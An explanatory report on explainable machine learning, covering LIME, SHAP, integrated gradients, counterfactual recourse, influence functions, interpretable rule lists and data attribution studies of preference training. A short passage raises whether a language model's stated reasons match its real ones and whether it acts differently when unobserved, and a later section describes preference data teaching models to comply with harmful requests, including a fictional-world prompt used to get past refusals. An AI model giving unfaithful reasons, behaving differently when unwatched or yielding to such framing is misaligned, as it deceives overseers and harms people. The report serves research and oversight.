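# Explainable Machine Learning: What Researchers, Companies and Governments Want from Explanations

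## What is an explanation of a machine learning model, and who wants one?

Explainable machine learning aims to help people understand what a learned model does and why. Such a model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a description of a case, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Lenders use models to approve credit, employers use them to filter job applicants, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In each case, somebody may ask why the model produced its output, and the output alone doesn't answer that. An explanation is anything offered as an answer, such as a list of the factors that counted most, a rule, a picture, a similar past case, or a sentence in plain words.

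Researchers were already building explanation facilities into rule-based expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Interest returned in the 2010s as neural networks, which are far harder to follow, overtook simpler methods on many tasks. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim reported more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the preceding five years. The US defence research agency DARPA began its programme on explainable AI that same year, and European data protection law drew lawyers into the subject. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification on it.

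### What training produces

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from three facts about an applicant. A simple model might look like this:

z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (late payments) + 3.0 × (debt ratio) − 0.1 × (average age of accounts in years)

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line only converts z into a number between 0 and 1. An applicant with one late payment, accounts that are six years old on average, and a debt ratio of 0.5 (she has used half of her available credit) has a z of −1.3, which gives a 21% chance of default. The lender rejects everyone above 20%, so it rejects her. These figures are illustrative, but lenders do use models of this form. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO fits its models by this method, logistic regression, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

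A programmer chose the shape of the formula and the three facts that go into it. A training procedure then adjusted the four numbers, the model's parameters, until the predicted defaults on past loans came close to the actual defaults, so nobody at the lender decided that a late payment should add 0.8. With four parameters, a person can still read the model as a set of rules. A neural network comes out of the same kind of procedure but has millions or billions of parameters, and people can't read it that way. Anyone who has the model file can print the parameters, but no single number stands for the rule that late payments count against an applicant. A late payment's effect on the output depends on long chains of arithmetic that also involve every other entry on the form.

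Whether a model is a black box depends on who is looking at it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know everything about it that matters for knowledge. Under this definition, which Zednik applies to AI in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues propose asking to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is interpretable.

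People can lack this knowledge because of secrecy or because of complexity. The draft specification that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March calls a model a "closed box" if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if its structure is unintelligible even on inspection. The lender's formula is a closed box to the refused applicant. Disclosing it would help her, because she could check it with a pocket calculator. A large neural network whose owner publishes every parameter is still an opaque box to almost everybody, including its makers, so disclosure does little to help people understand it.

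### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid an opaque box is to build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can understand it by reading the model itself. Lipton calls this property transparency and distinguishes three kinds. In the first, a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. In the second, each input and parameter has its own meaning. In the third, the training procedure is understood well enough to prove, for example, that it settles on a single solution. The loan formula is transparent in all three ways.

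Lipton warns against treating that as a property of whole families of models. A linear formula with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to work through than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity, because the people most at risk are also the ones who get vaccinated.

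The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. The procedure might estimate how much each input contributed to an output, or find the past cases most similar to the present one. The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't limit the model's complexity. Lipton compares it with the way people give reasons for their decisions without any access to the workings of their brains.

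An explanation can be local, accounting for one output, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, "The late payment took this applicant over the limit" is a local explanation, and "Each late payment adds 0.8 to z, whoever the applicant is" is a global one. In the formula, the local statement follows from the global one, but a complex model may weigh a late payment heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another, so it isn't safe to generalise from a single case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticises most of the methods then available on these grounds, because at best they give explanations that are reliable locally but misleading about the model as a whole.

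The most important distinction is between faithful explanations and merely plausible ones. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to play a game while another learned to put its strategy into words. Training rewarded the second model for producing what human players had said about their own play, so its explanations could sound right whatever the first model was doing. Institutions can also give plausible but unfaithful explanations. Lipton cites reports that college admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

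The ISO/IEC draft allows an explanation to be of either kind. It can express a rationale, which is the information the decision was actually based on, or a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it played a part. So a lender could tell the applicant that her accounts are too new, which might be true and might be adequate grounds for refusal, when her score actually depended on her postcode. She could not detect this from the letter, and researchers need special tests to detect it in a model.

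Authors do not agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the literature into three positions. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, others hold that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and a third group uses the two words interchangeably. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and universities used them interchangeably. The published ISO/IEC specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and puts everything under "explainability". In this report, explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that produces explanations of machine learning models for people. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works, and also the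 research that pursues such understanding.

### Six purposes

Lipton argues that people want explanations when a model's test score doesn't capture what they care about in use. In his example, a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct for the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive, and measuring the model's accuracy on the same records would not have revealed the problem.

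People want quite different things from explanations. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 publications and identifies 29 "desiderata", things that explanations are supposed to help people obtain, from debugging and legal compliance to scientific insight and human control. It assigns these to five groups: developers, users, affected parties, deployers (those who decide to put a system to work) and regulators. Many of the 29 overlap, and most fall under six purposes. The refused loan shows how much these purposes differ, since each party starts from the same 21%.

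The developer wants to find faults. She asks whether the model relies on a pattern that will not hold next year, or whether a quirk in the records made one missed payment look like two. An explanation succeeds if it leads her to an error she can fix.

The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the advice. Langer and colleagues class him as a user, like a doctor with a diagnostic system or a judge with a risk score. He may know something the model has no input for, such as that the late payment was the bank's mistake. He needs enough insight to follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Langer and colleagues point out that he can trust the system too much or too little.

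The applicant wants to contest the decision or change the next one. She asks why the lender refused her when it accepted others, which is a contrastive question. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation she could use: it must rest on claims that could turn out false, and there must be some way to challenge those claims and correct the decision if they are. Unlike "Your profile does not meet our criteria", "You made one late payment" meets the first condition, because she could disprove it with her bank statements. She might also ask what would have been enough for the lender to accept her. With no late payment, her risk falls to 11%, and with a debt ratio of 0.47 instead of 0.5, it falls just under the limit.

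The lender's compliance staff and the regulator are concerned with all the cases, not just hers. They need to show or check that the model obeys the law, for instance that it does not discriminate by sex or ethnicity. Langer and colleagues therefore expect the affected person in a fairness complaint to want a local explanation and the regulator to want a global one.

A scientist with no stake in the loan, such as an economist, might study the model to learn why people default. The economist could mistake association for cause, because late payments may cause default or may only be an early sign of a lost job. Lipton argues that interpretation can supply hypotheses, which scientists must then test by other means. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), earth scientists use explanations to test whether the dependencies a model has learned are physically plausible.

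Overseeing capable AI systems, the newest of the six purposes, becomes relevant when the lender replaces the three-input formula with a general language model. The model is given the whole file, reads the bank statements, looks up the employer and drafts the refusal letter. The laboratory that trained the model, and a government worried about what such models might do, would ask whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that produced the refusal, and whether the model would behave the same way if nobody were checking. The older lists of stakeholders have no category for those who ask these questions, though Langer and colleagues do include safety and human control among their desiderata. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) names societal oversight as something explanations must support.

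| Purpose | Who asks | Question about the refused loan | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Developers | Does the score rest on an error or a fluke in the data? | The developer finds a real fault and can repair it |
| Deciding whether to follow advice | Users, such as loan officers and doctors | Should I go along with this score, for this person? | The user follows good advice and rejects bad advice |
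| Contesting a decision | People affected | Why me, and what would have changed the result? | The applicant can check the stated grounds and get a wrong decision reversed |
| Showing compliance | Firms and regulators | Does the model treat all applicants as the law requires? | An auditor would notice a breach if there were one |
| Learning about the world | Scientists | Does this pattern reveal why people default? | The pattern yields a hypothesis that holds up in independent tests |
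| Overseeing capable AI systems | Laboratories and governments | Did the model refuse for the reasons it gave, and would it act the same way unobserved? | Overseers detect dangerous behaviour in time to prevent harm |

An explanation that serves one audience may be useless to another. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) gives the example of clinicians, who want to inspect what each factor contributed to a prediction, and patients, who need an accessible account that does not alarm them. Partnership on AI, the non-profit behind *Explainable AI in Practice*, organised a workshop in 2020 for developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. Participants came to a similar view, that an explanation should help somebody reach a goal and is hard to judge without knowing who that person is and what the goal is.

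The purposes can also conflict. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that a debt ratio of 0.47 would have been enough. If she owes $5,000 against a credit limit of $10,000, she can ask her card company to raise the limit to $10,700. Her ratio then falls below 0.47 and her score from the model drops below 20%, though she hasn't repaid any debt. The explanation was faithful and she could act on it, but it made the score a worse predictor of repayment. Lipton notes that borrowers use this manoeuvre to improve their credit ratings, and Tomsett and colleagues give it as a reason for lenders to be wary of explaining too much.

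Understanding a model also does not always achieve the purpose people wanted it for. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and a person being able to know whether it is fair. Explanations can always help people know, but they make the system fairer only if somebody acts on what they reveal. Learning that her postcode counted against her does not by itself get an applicant the loan. An explanation can even reduce trust when the lender wanted to increase it, because a loan officer who sees where a model fails may rely on it less. These are largely arguments from principle. Most of the publications that Langer and colleagues collected assert that explanations satisfy one desideratum or another, and only a small share test the claim empirically.

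## How are single predictions explained?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that scores each applicant, and approves those who score at least 55. The average score is 50. The lender turns down a new applicant who scores 40 and whose income and debt are both above average. Because the network is opaque, any explanation of the refusal has to be post hoc, and several procedures are in common use. Depending on the procedure and its settings, the explanation can be that her income helped her, hurt her or made no difference, and each answer is correct for a slightly different question.

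To keep the arithmetic short, this network uses only income and debt. The lender can enter her figures one at a time, with the average standing in for the other:

| Income entered | Debt entered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 50 |
| Hers | Average | 60 |
| Average | Hers | 40 |
| Hers | Hers | 40 |

Her income is worth 10 points next to an average debt and nothing next to her own debt. For values in between, assume that the network computes

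score = 50 + 10i − 10d − 10id

where i is 0 for the average income and 1 for hers, and d is 0 for the average debt and 1 for hers. The figures are invented. Most of the procedures below work without the formula, but it allows a reader to check their results by hand.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks roughly straight close to any one point, so a simple formula can stand in for it there. The procedure has five steps:

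1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. In the loan they are her income and her debt, and a part is "absent" when the average replaces it.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Weight each variant by its nearness to the original case. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that the user sets.
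5. Fit a linear formula with at most K terms to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the error g makes in copying the real model f, with weights π that make nearby variants count more. Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity.

The loan has only four variants, the rows of the table. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula has coefficients of +5 for income and −15 for debt. If each absent part cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become +2 and −18. As the width σ shrinks further, they approach 0 and −20. Only σ has changed, while the network and the applicant are the same. Besides the width, the user chooses the parts, the measure of distance, the number of variants and K.

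LIME needs no access to the model's internals, and its running time is the time the model takes to process all the variants. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 combined decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 variants. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

The method has proved useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern in the message headers that would not hold elsewhere, and its test accuracy did not reveal this.

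A poor choice of parts can hide the real reason for a prediction. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, a list of present and absent patches won't show that. A straight-line formula can also fit the model badly even near the case, but the user can detect this by measuring the formula's error on the variants.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In an explanation, features take the place of people. The method starts from the average score, adds the applicant's details one at a time, and records how far each one moves the score. If income comes first, it moves the score from 50 to 60, and debt then moves it from 60 to 40. If debt comes first, it moves the score from 50 to 40, and income then changes nothing. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect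 over the two orders, which is +5 for income (the average of +10 and 0) and −15 for debt (the average of −20 and −10). The two values add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average of 50.

With M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are available, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

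Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on this formula. They set three conditions for explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. The total must equal the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more, whichever other features are present. They showed that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME with its usual settings does not. In the loan example, the equal-weight formula, 52.5 + 5i − 15d, breaks the first condition because it gives the applicant 42.5 instead of her score of 40.

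This result, often taken as a reason to prefer SHAP, holds only after the user has decided what an absent feature means. Suppose the lender compares her not with the average applicant, as above, but with its typical successful applicant, who has average debt, an income twice as far above average as hers (i = 2 and d = 0), and a score of 70. The same calculation now gives −5 for income and −25 for debt, which account for the 30 points between 70 and her score of 40. Her income now lowers her score, although it raised it in the first comparison. Both sets of numbers satisfy all three conditions. The average applicant is the right baseline for someone asking why she scored below most people. The successful applicant better suits her own question, which is why the lender refused her when it accepted others.

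The user also has to choose how to fill in the missing values when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using the values that the missing features tend to take in people who share the known values. That is hard to estimate, so in practice they often assume that the features are independent. This can produce unlikely applicants, such as someone with no income and a very large mortgage, and the explanation then depends on how the model treats them. Under the original definition, if postcode is correlated with income, it can get a share of the score even in a model that uses only income, because knowing the postcode changes the expected output.

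Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, which is over a billion combinations for 30 features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no fast general method is known, and describes two ways to deal with this. Kernel SHAP works with any model. It samples combinations and fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is simply its weight times its distance from the average. In the lender's old formula, a late payment had a weight of 0.8, so if the average were 0.5 late payments, an applicant with one would get 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.4 on z.

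SHAP shows a loan officer how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score, which is useful if he knows something about one of the features. But he could easily misread these contributions. Suppose SHAP attributes a loss of 15 points to an applicant's debt, and he finds that the recorded debt is wrong and her actual debt is average. Correcting the record raises her score by 20 points, from 40 to 60. The figures differ because SHAP averages the effect of debt over different orderings of the features, and one ordering uses the effect for someone with average income, which she doesn't have.

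### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Removing parts one by one is slow when there are many of them, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. For neural networks, it is faster to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all the inputs and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. Researchers often colour each pixel by the size of its gradient and call the picture a saliency map. Developers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a network that recognises an animal is responding to the animal or to the background.

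At the applicant's own values, the gradient is 0 for income and −20 for debt. The gradient accurately describes how a small change would affect her score, but it is a poor explanation of the score itself, because a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. For example, a network might lower the score for each late payment up to five and ignore any beyond that. For somebody with seven late payments, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though the late payments caused the rejection.

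*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed a remedy in 2017. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reads this as the model's cumulative sensitivity to the feature along the line. In the loan example, the line runs from the average applicant to the real one. Income's gradient falls steadily from 10 to 0 on the way, so its average is 5. Debt's goes from −10 to −20, with an average of −15. These match the Shapley values because the formula is so simple, and in most networks the two methods give different numbers.

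The method meets two conditions that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out. First, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero share. Second, two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same explanation, even if they are built differently. The shares also add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

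The user still has to choose the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for pictures and, for text, an input whose numerical representation is all zeros. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no share of the output even if the object in the picture is a black cat.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, often tens to hundreds of them, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. The method also requires a model that has gradients and enough access to compute them. A developer has that access, but the refused applicant doesn't, and neither does an auditor who can only submit cases and see the scores. A map that looks sensible to a person may still fail basic tests of whether it depends on what the network learned.

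### Counterfactuals and recourse

The refused applicant might reasonably want to know what would have got her the loan, not how the 40 breaks down. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that with the average debt she would have scored 60 and passed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They stress that a firm can do this without explaining the system's internal logic.

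The average debt is more than she needs, though. To find the nearest passing case, they solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far apart the two applicants are. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. A computer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. In the loan example the target is 55. If the distance is the sum of the changes in income and debt on the scale used above, the best x′ leaves her income unchanged and closes three-quarters of the gap between her debt and the average. The search also shows that, at her present debt, no increase in income would have changed her score, although SHAP gave her income a share of +5 or −5.

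Finding a counterfactual requires a search that may run the model hundreds or thousands of times, though gradients make it faster. Choosing how to measure distance takes the most judgement. Somebody has to decide how many dollars of debt are equivalent to one year of employment, and a common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature usually varies. Different distance measures give different counterfactuals. Even with one measure, several counterfactuals may be almost equally close to the original input, and the lender can choose which to mention.

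The nearest passing case may also be one that the applicant can't reach. If the model uses age, the shortest route to a pass might be to be four years younger. As advice this is useless, since nobody can act on it. (As grounds for a complaint it could be very useful, because it shows that her age affected the result.) *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) therefore restricts the search to things people can do. For a person x whom the model has refused, it looks for

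the action a in A(x) with the lowest cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = +1

where +1 means acceptance and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero. Other features might be able to move in one direction only, as age can rise but not fall. The cost is zero for doing nothing and never falls as a change gets larger.

For linear models, the solver either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists, in which case the person has no recourse. Such a proof also matters to regulators, because an auditor could run the search for every refused applicant, count those with no recourse, and check whether they disproportionately belong to one group. Whoever runs the search must specify which actions are permitted and how hard each one is, and a lender's idea of what is easy may not match the applicant's.

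Lecture slides from BigInsight (2021) list further requirements for a good counterfactual. It should change only a few features, resemble real people, respect cause and effect, and come with alternatives. Cause and effect is the hardest requirement to meet. A counterfactual might tell someone to get a degree while her age and savings stay the same, which she can't do. Even advice she can follow may not improve her finances. For example, a higher credit limit lowers her debt ratio even if she repays nothing. A counterfactual also describes only the current model, so if the lender retrains it next year, she may pay off her debt and find that the pass mark has changed.

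### Tracing an output to training examples

All these methods explain a score by the applicant's own details, while data attribution explains it by the examples the model learned from. If a clerk recorded a batch of repaid loans as defaults, applicants who resemble those borrowers will get lower scores, and breaking the score down by income and debt won't show why. Data attribution is mainly for developers, who can correct the records and retrain the model.

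The obvious test is to delete one past loan, retrain, and see whether the applicant's score moves. With a million past loans, that takes a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique from robust statistics. It estimates how the parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the result for the case in question:

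influence of example i = −∇L(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, for either the case or the training example. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. A positive result means giving the example more weight would increase the loss on the case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language classifiers and flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction.

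The difficulty is the size of H, which has 16 entries for the lender's old four-parameter formula but 49 quintillion for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix out by computing only its products with particular vectors. The user has to decide how rough an approximation to accept. The theory also assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, but Koh and Liang still found the estimates informative for them, and used the estimates to find errors in datasets. Finally, the formula assumes a tiny change, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a large group of examples can shift the parameters a long way. Their second-order correction brought the estimates closer to the results of actual retraining in linear models.

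For large language models, it is hard to check an attribution because nobody knows which training texts really caused a behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore plants harmful, contaminated or booby-trapped examples in the training data of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measures whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Influence functions can also be misled by surface wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they highlighted training texts about law or tax merely because those words appeared in the prompt. Its alternative compares texts by the concepts a model represents internally. Influence estimates can also be added up across documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a study that did this to see which kinds of text shaped a model's answers about people's beliefs and intentions.

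Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its Olmo language models together with their training data and intermediate versions, so researchers can trace behaviour that nobody introduced on purpose. This work concentrates on preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined why OLMo 2 7B, after preference training, complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction. One example was a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for complying and refusing answers. It then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference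 in activations between the preferred and rejected answers matched the direction of that average. Most of the top pairs involved requests for crude or mocking material, such as a comic trading card about a real American football player, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected labels cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The larger reduction suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing once Goodfire had built the probe, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method related to influence functions and $500 for having another language model read the pairs. But the two more expensive methods did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs.

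A larger study followed in June, and Ai2 (2026) published an account of it in September. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what preference training would teach a model. Their main dataset was Ai2's Dolci, which has 259,922 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They ran every pair through a model that had not yet had preference training and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They grouped related dictionary items into concepts, and the pairs by topic. Within each topic, they measured whether a concept appeared more in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. If it did, they predicted that training would strengthen it.

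They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for most of the variation in how much each concept changed (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). The R² was 0.58 for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

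One prediction was that the model would become more willing to help with harmful requests. In one of the pairs responsible, shown in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer there. The preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Bhalla and colleagues ranked the pairs by how strongly they rewarded compliance over refusal, dropped the top 5% and retrained. They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes the training objective so that the model learns less from pairs that reward compliance and more from those that reward refusal. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses on their safety tests.

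| Model | Before preference training | After, with all pairs | After, without the top 5% | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B (trained on a different set of pairs) | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Dropping the pairs lowered accuracy on general tests by at most one percentage point. Reward shaping achieved lower rates, but on one test of harmless requests, Olmo 3 7B complied with only 80% after shaping, compared with 98% after ordinary preference training. For each method, the table shows the best of the settings that Bhalla and colleagues tried, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Anyone can read the individual pairs at the top of the ranking, but the retraining shows only that thousands of them together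 made a difference.

Narrower behaviours proved much harder to remove. Before preference training, the model gave 37 web links that led nowhere in response to 100 prompts asking for help with sensitive topics. After preference training, it gave 412. Bhalla and colleagues removed all 9,732 pairs whose preferred answer contained a link, but the retrained model still gave 354. Filtering also failed for a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish. The data from an earlier stage of training contained a much larger group of similar stories, which may explain this second failure.

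*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports the same difficulty in that earlier stage, where models learn from example answers. Its experiments scored 25,000 training examples with several attribution methods, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained a version of Olmo 3. Most of the behaviours remained, except refusal. Goodfire also had its clearest successes with refusal, so those successes may reflect the nature of refusal more than how well data attribution works in general. One hypothesis in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* is that some examples carry a behaviour in a form too mild for a filter to catch, but nobody has yet identified the examples responsible.

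## When can the model itself be made readable?

Post hoc methods all start from a finished black box, and they produced conflicting explanations for the same refused applicant. A lender can avoid this problem by using a model that is interpretable by design. The four-parameter loan formula is such a model, but it is rigid because a tenth late payment adds the same 0.8 as the first. Researchers have developed more flexible models that people can still read. On some tables of data, these models are as accurate as black boxes, but on images and text they can be much less accurate.

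### Short rules and scorecards

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and gives a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf. A rule list is a simpler version with a single chain of rules. Tree-building methods from the 1980s choose one question at a time and never reconsider the tree as a whole. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such methods can use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes searching for the model that minimises

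(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error per 100 cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so an algorithm called CORELS uses mathematical proofs to skip large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested within two years:

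1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that COMPAS and a rule list have similar error rates on the Broward County data. Defendants can check the rule list against their own records, and anyone can see that it treats young men and young women differently.

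A scoring system assigns points to a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have long designed these systems by hand. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches for the whole-number points, between −10 and 10, that best fit the data, with a penalty for each fact used. One of its models predicts arrest within three years of release from five facts. For example, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The predicted risk is 27% for a total of 0 and 73% for a total of 2.

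### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in the loan formula with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted chance of the outcome, each x is a feature and each f is a curve of any shape. The function g converts the chance into log odds, which is the z in the loan formula. Each curve has the feature's value on the horizontal axis, and its height at a person's value is the amount that the feature adds to z. The curves average zero over the training data, so a height above zero means higher risk than average. Adding up the heights and β₀ gives the prediction exactly.

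*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that predicts death from pneumonia. The model's curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A straight line could not show that age hardly matters before 50.

One curve per feature cannot capture interactions, such as the one between income and debt in the lender's neural network. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps. Their procedure fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that would reduce the remaining errors. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. This method cannot capture interactions among three or more features.

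The best-known version today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes InterpretML, the free software package that provides it.

### The pneumonia case

Lipton's example of a model that rated asthma patients as low risk comes from a real project. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.

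The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead, where the weight on asthma was easy to change.

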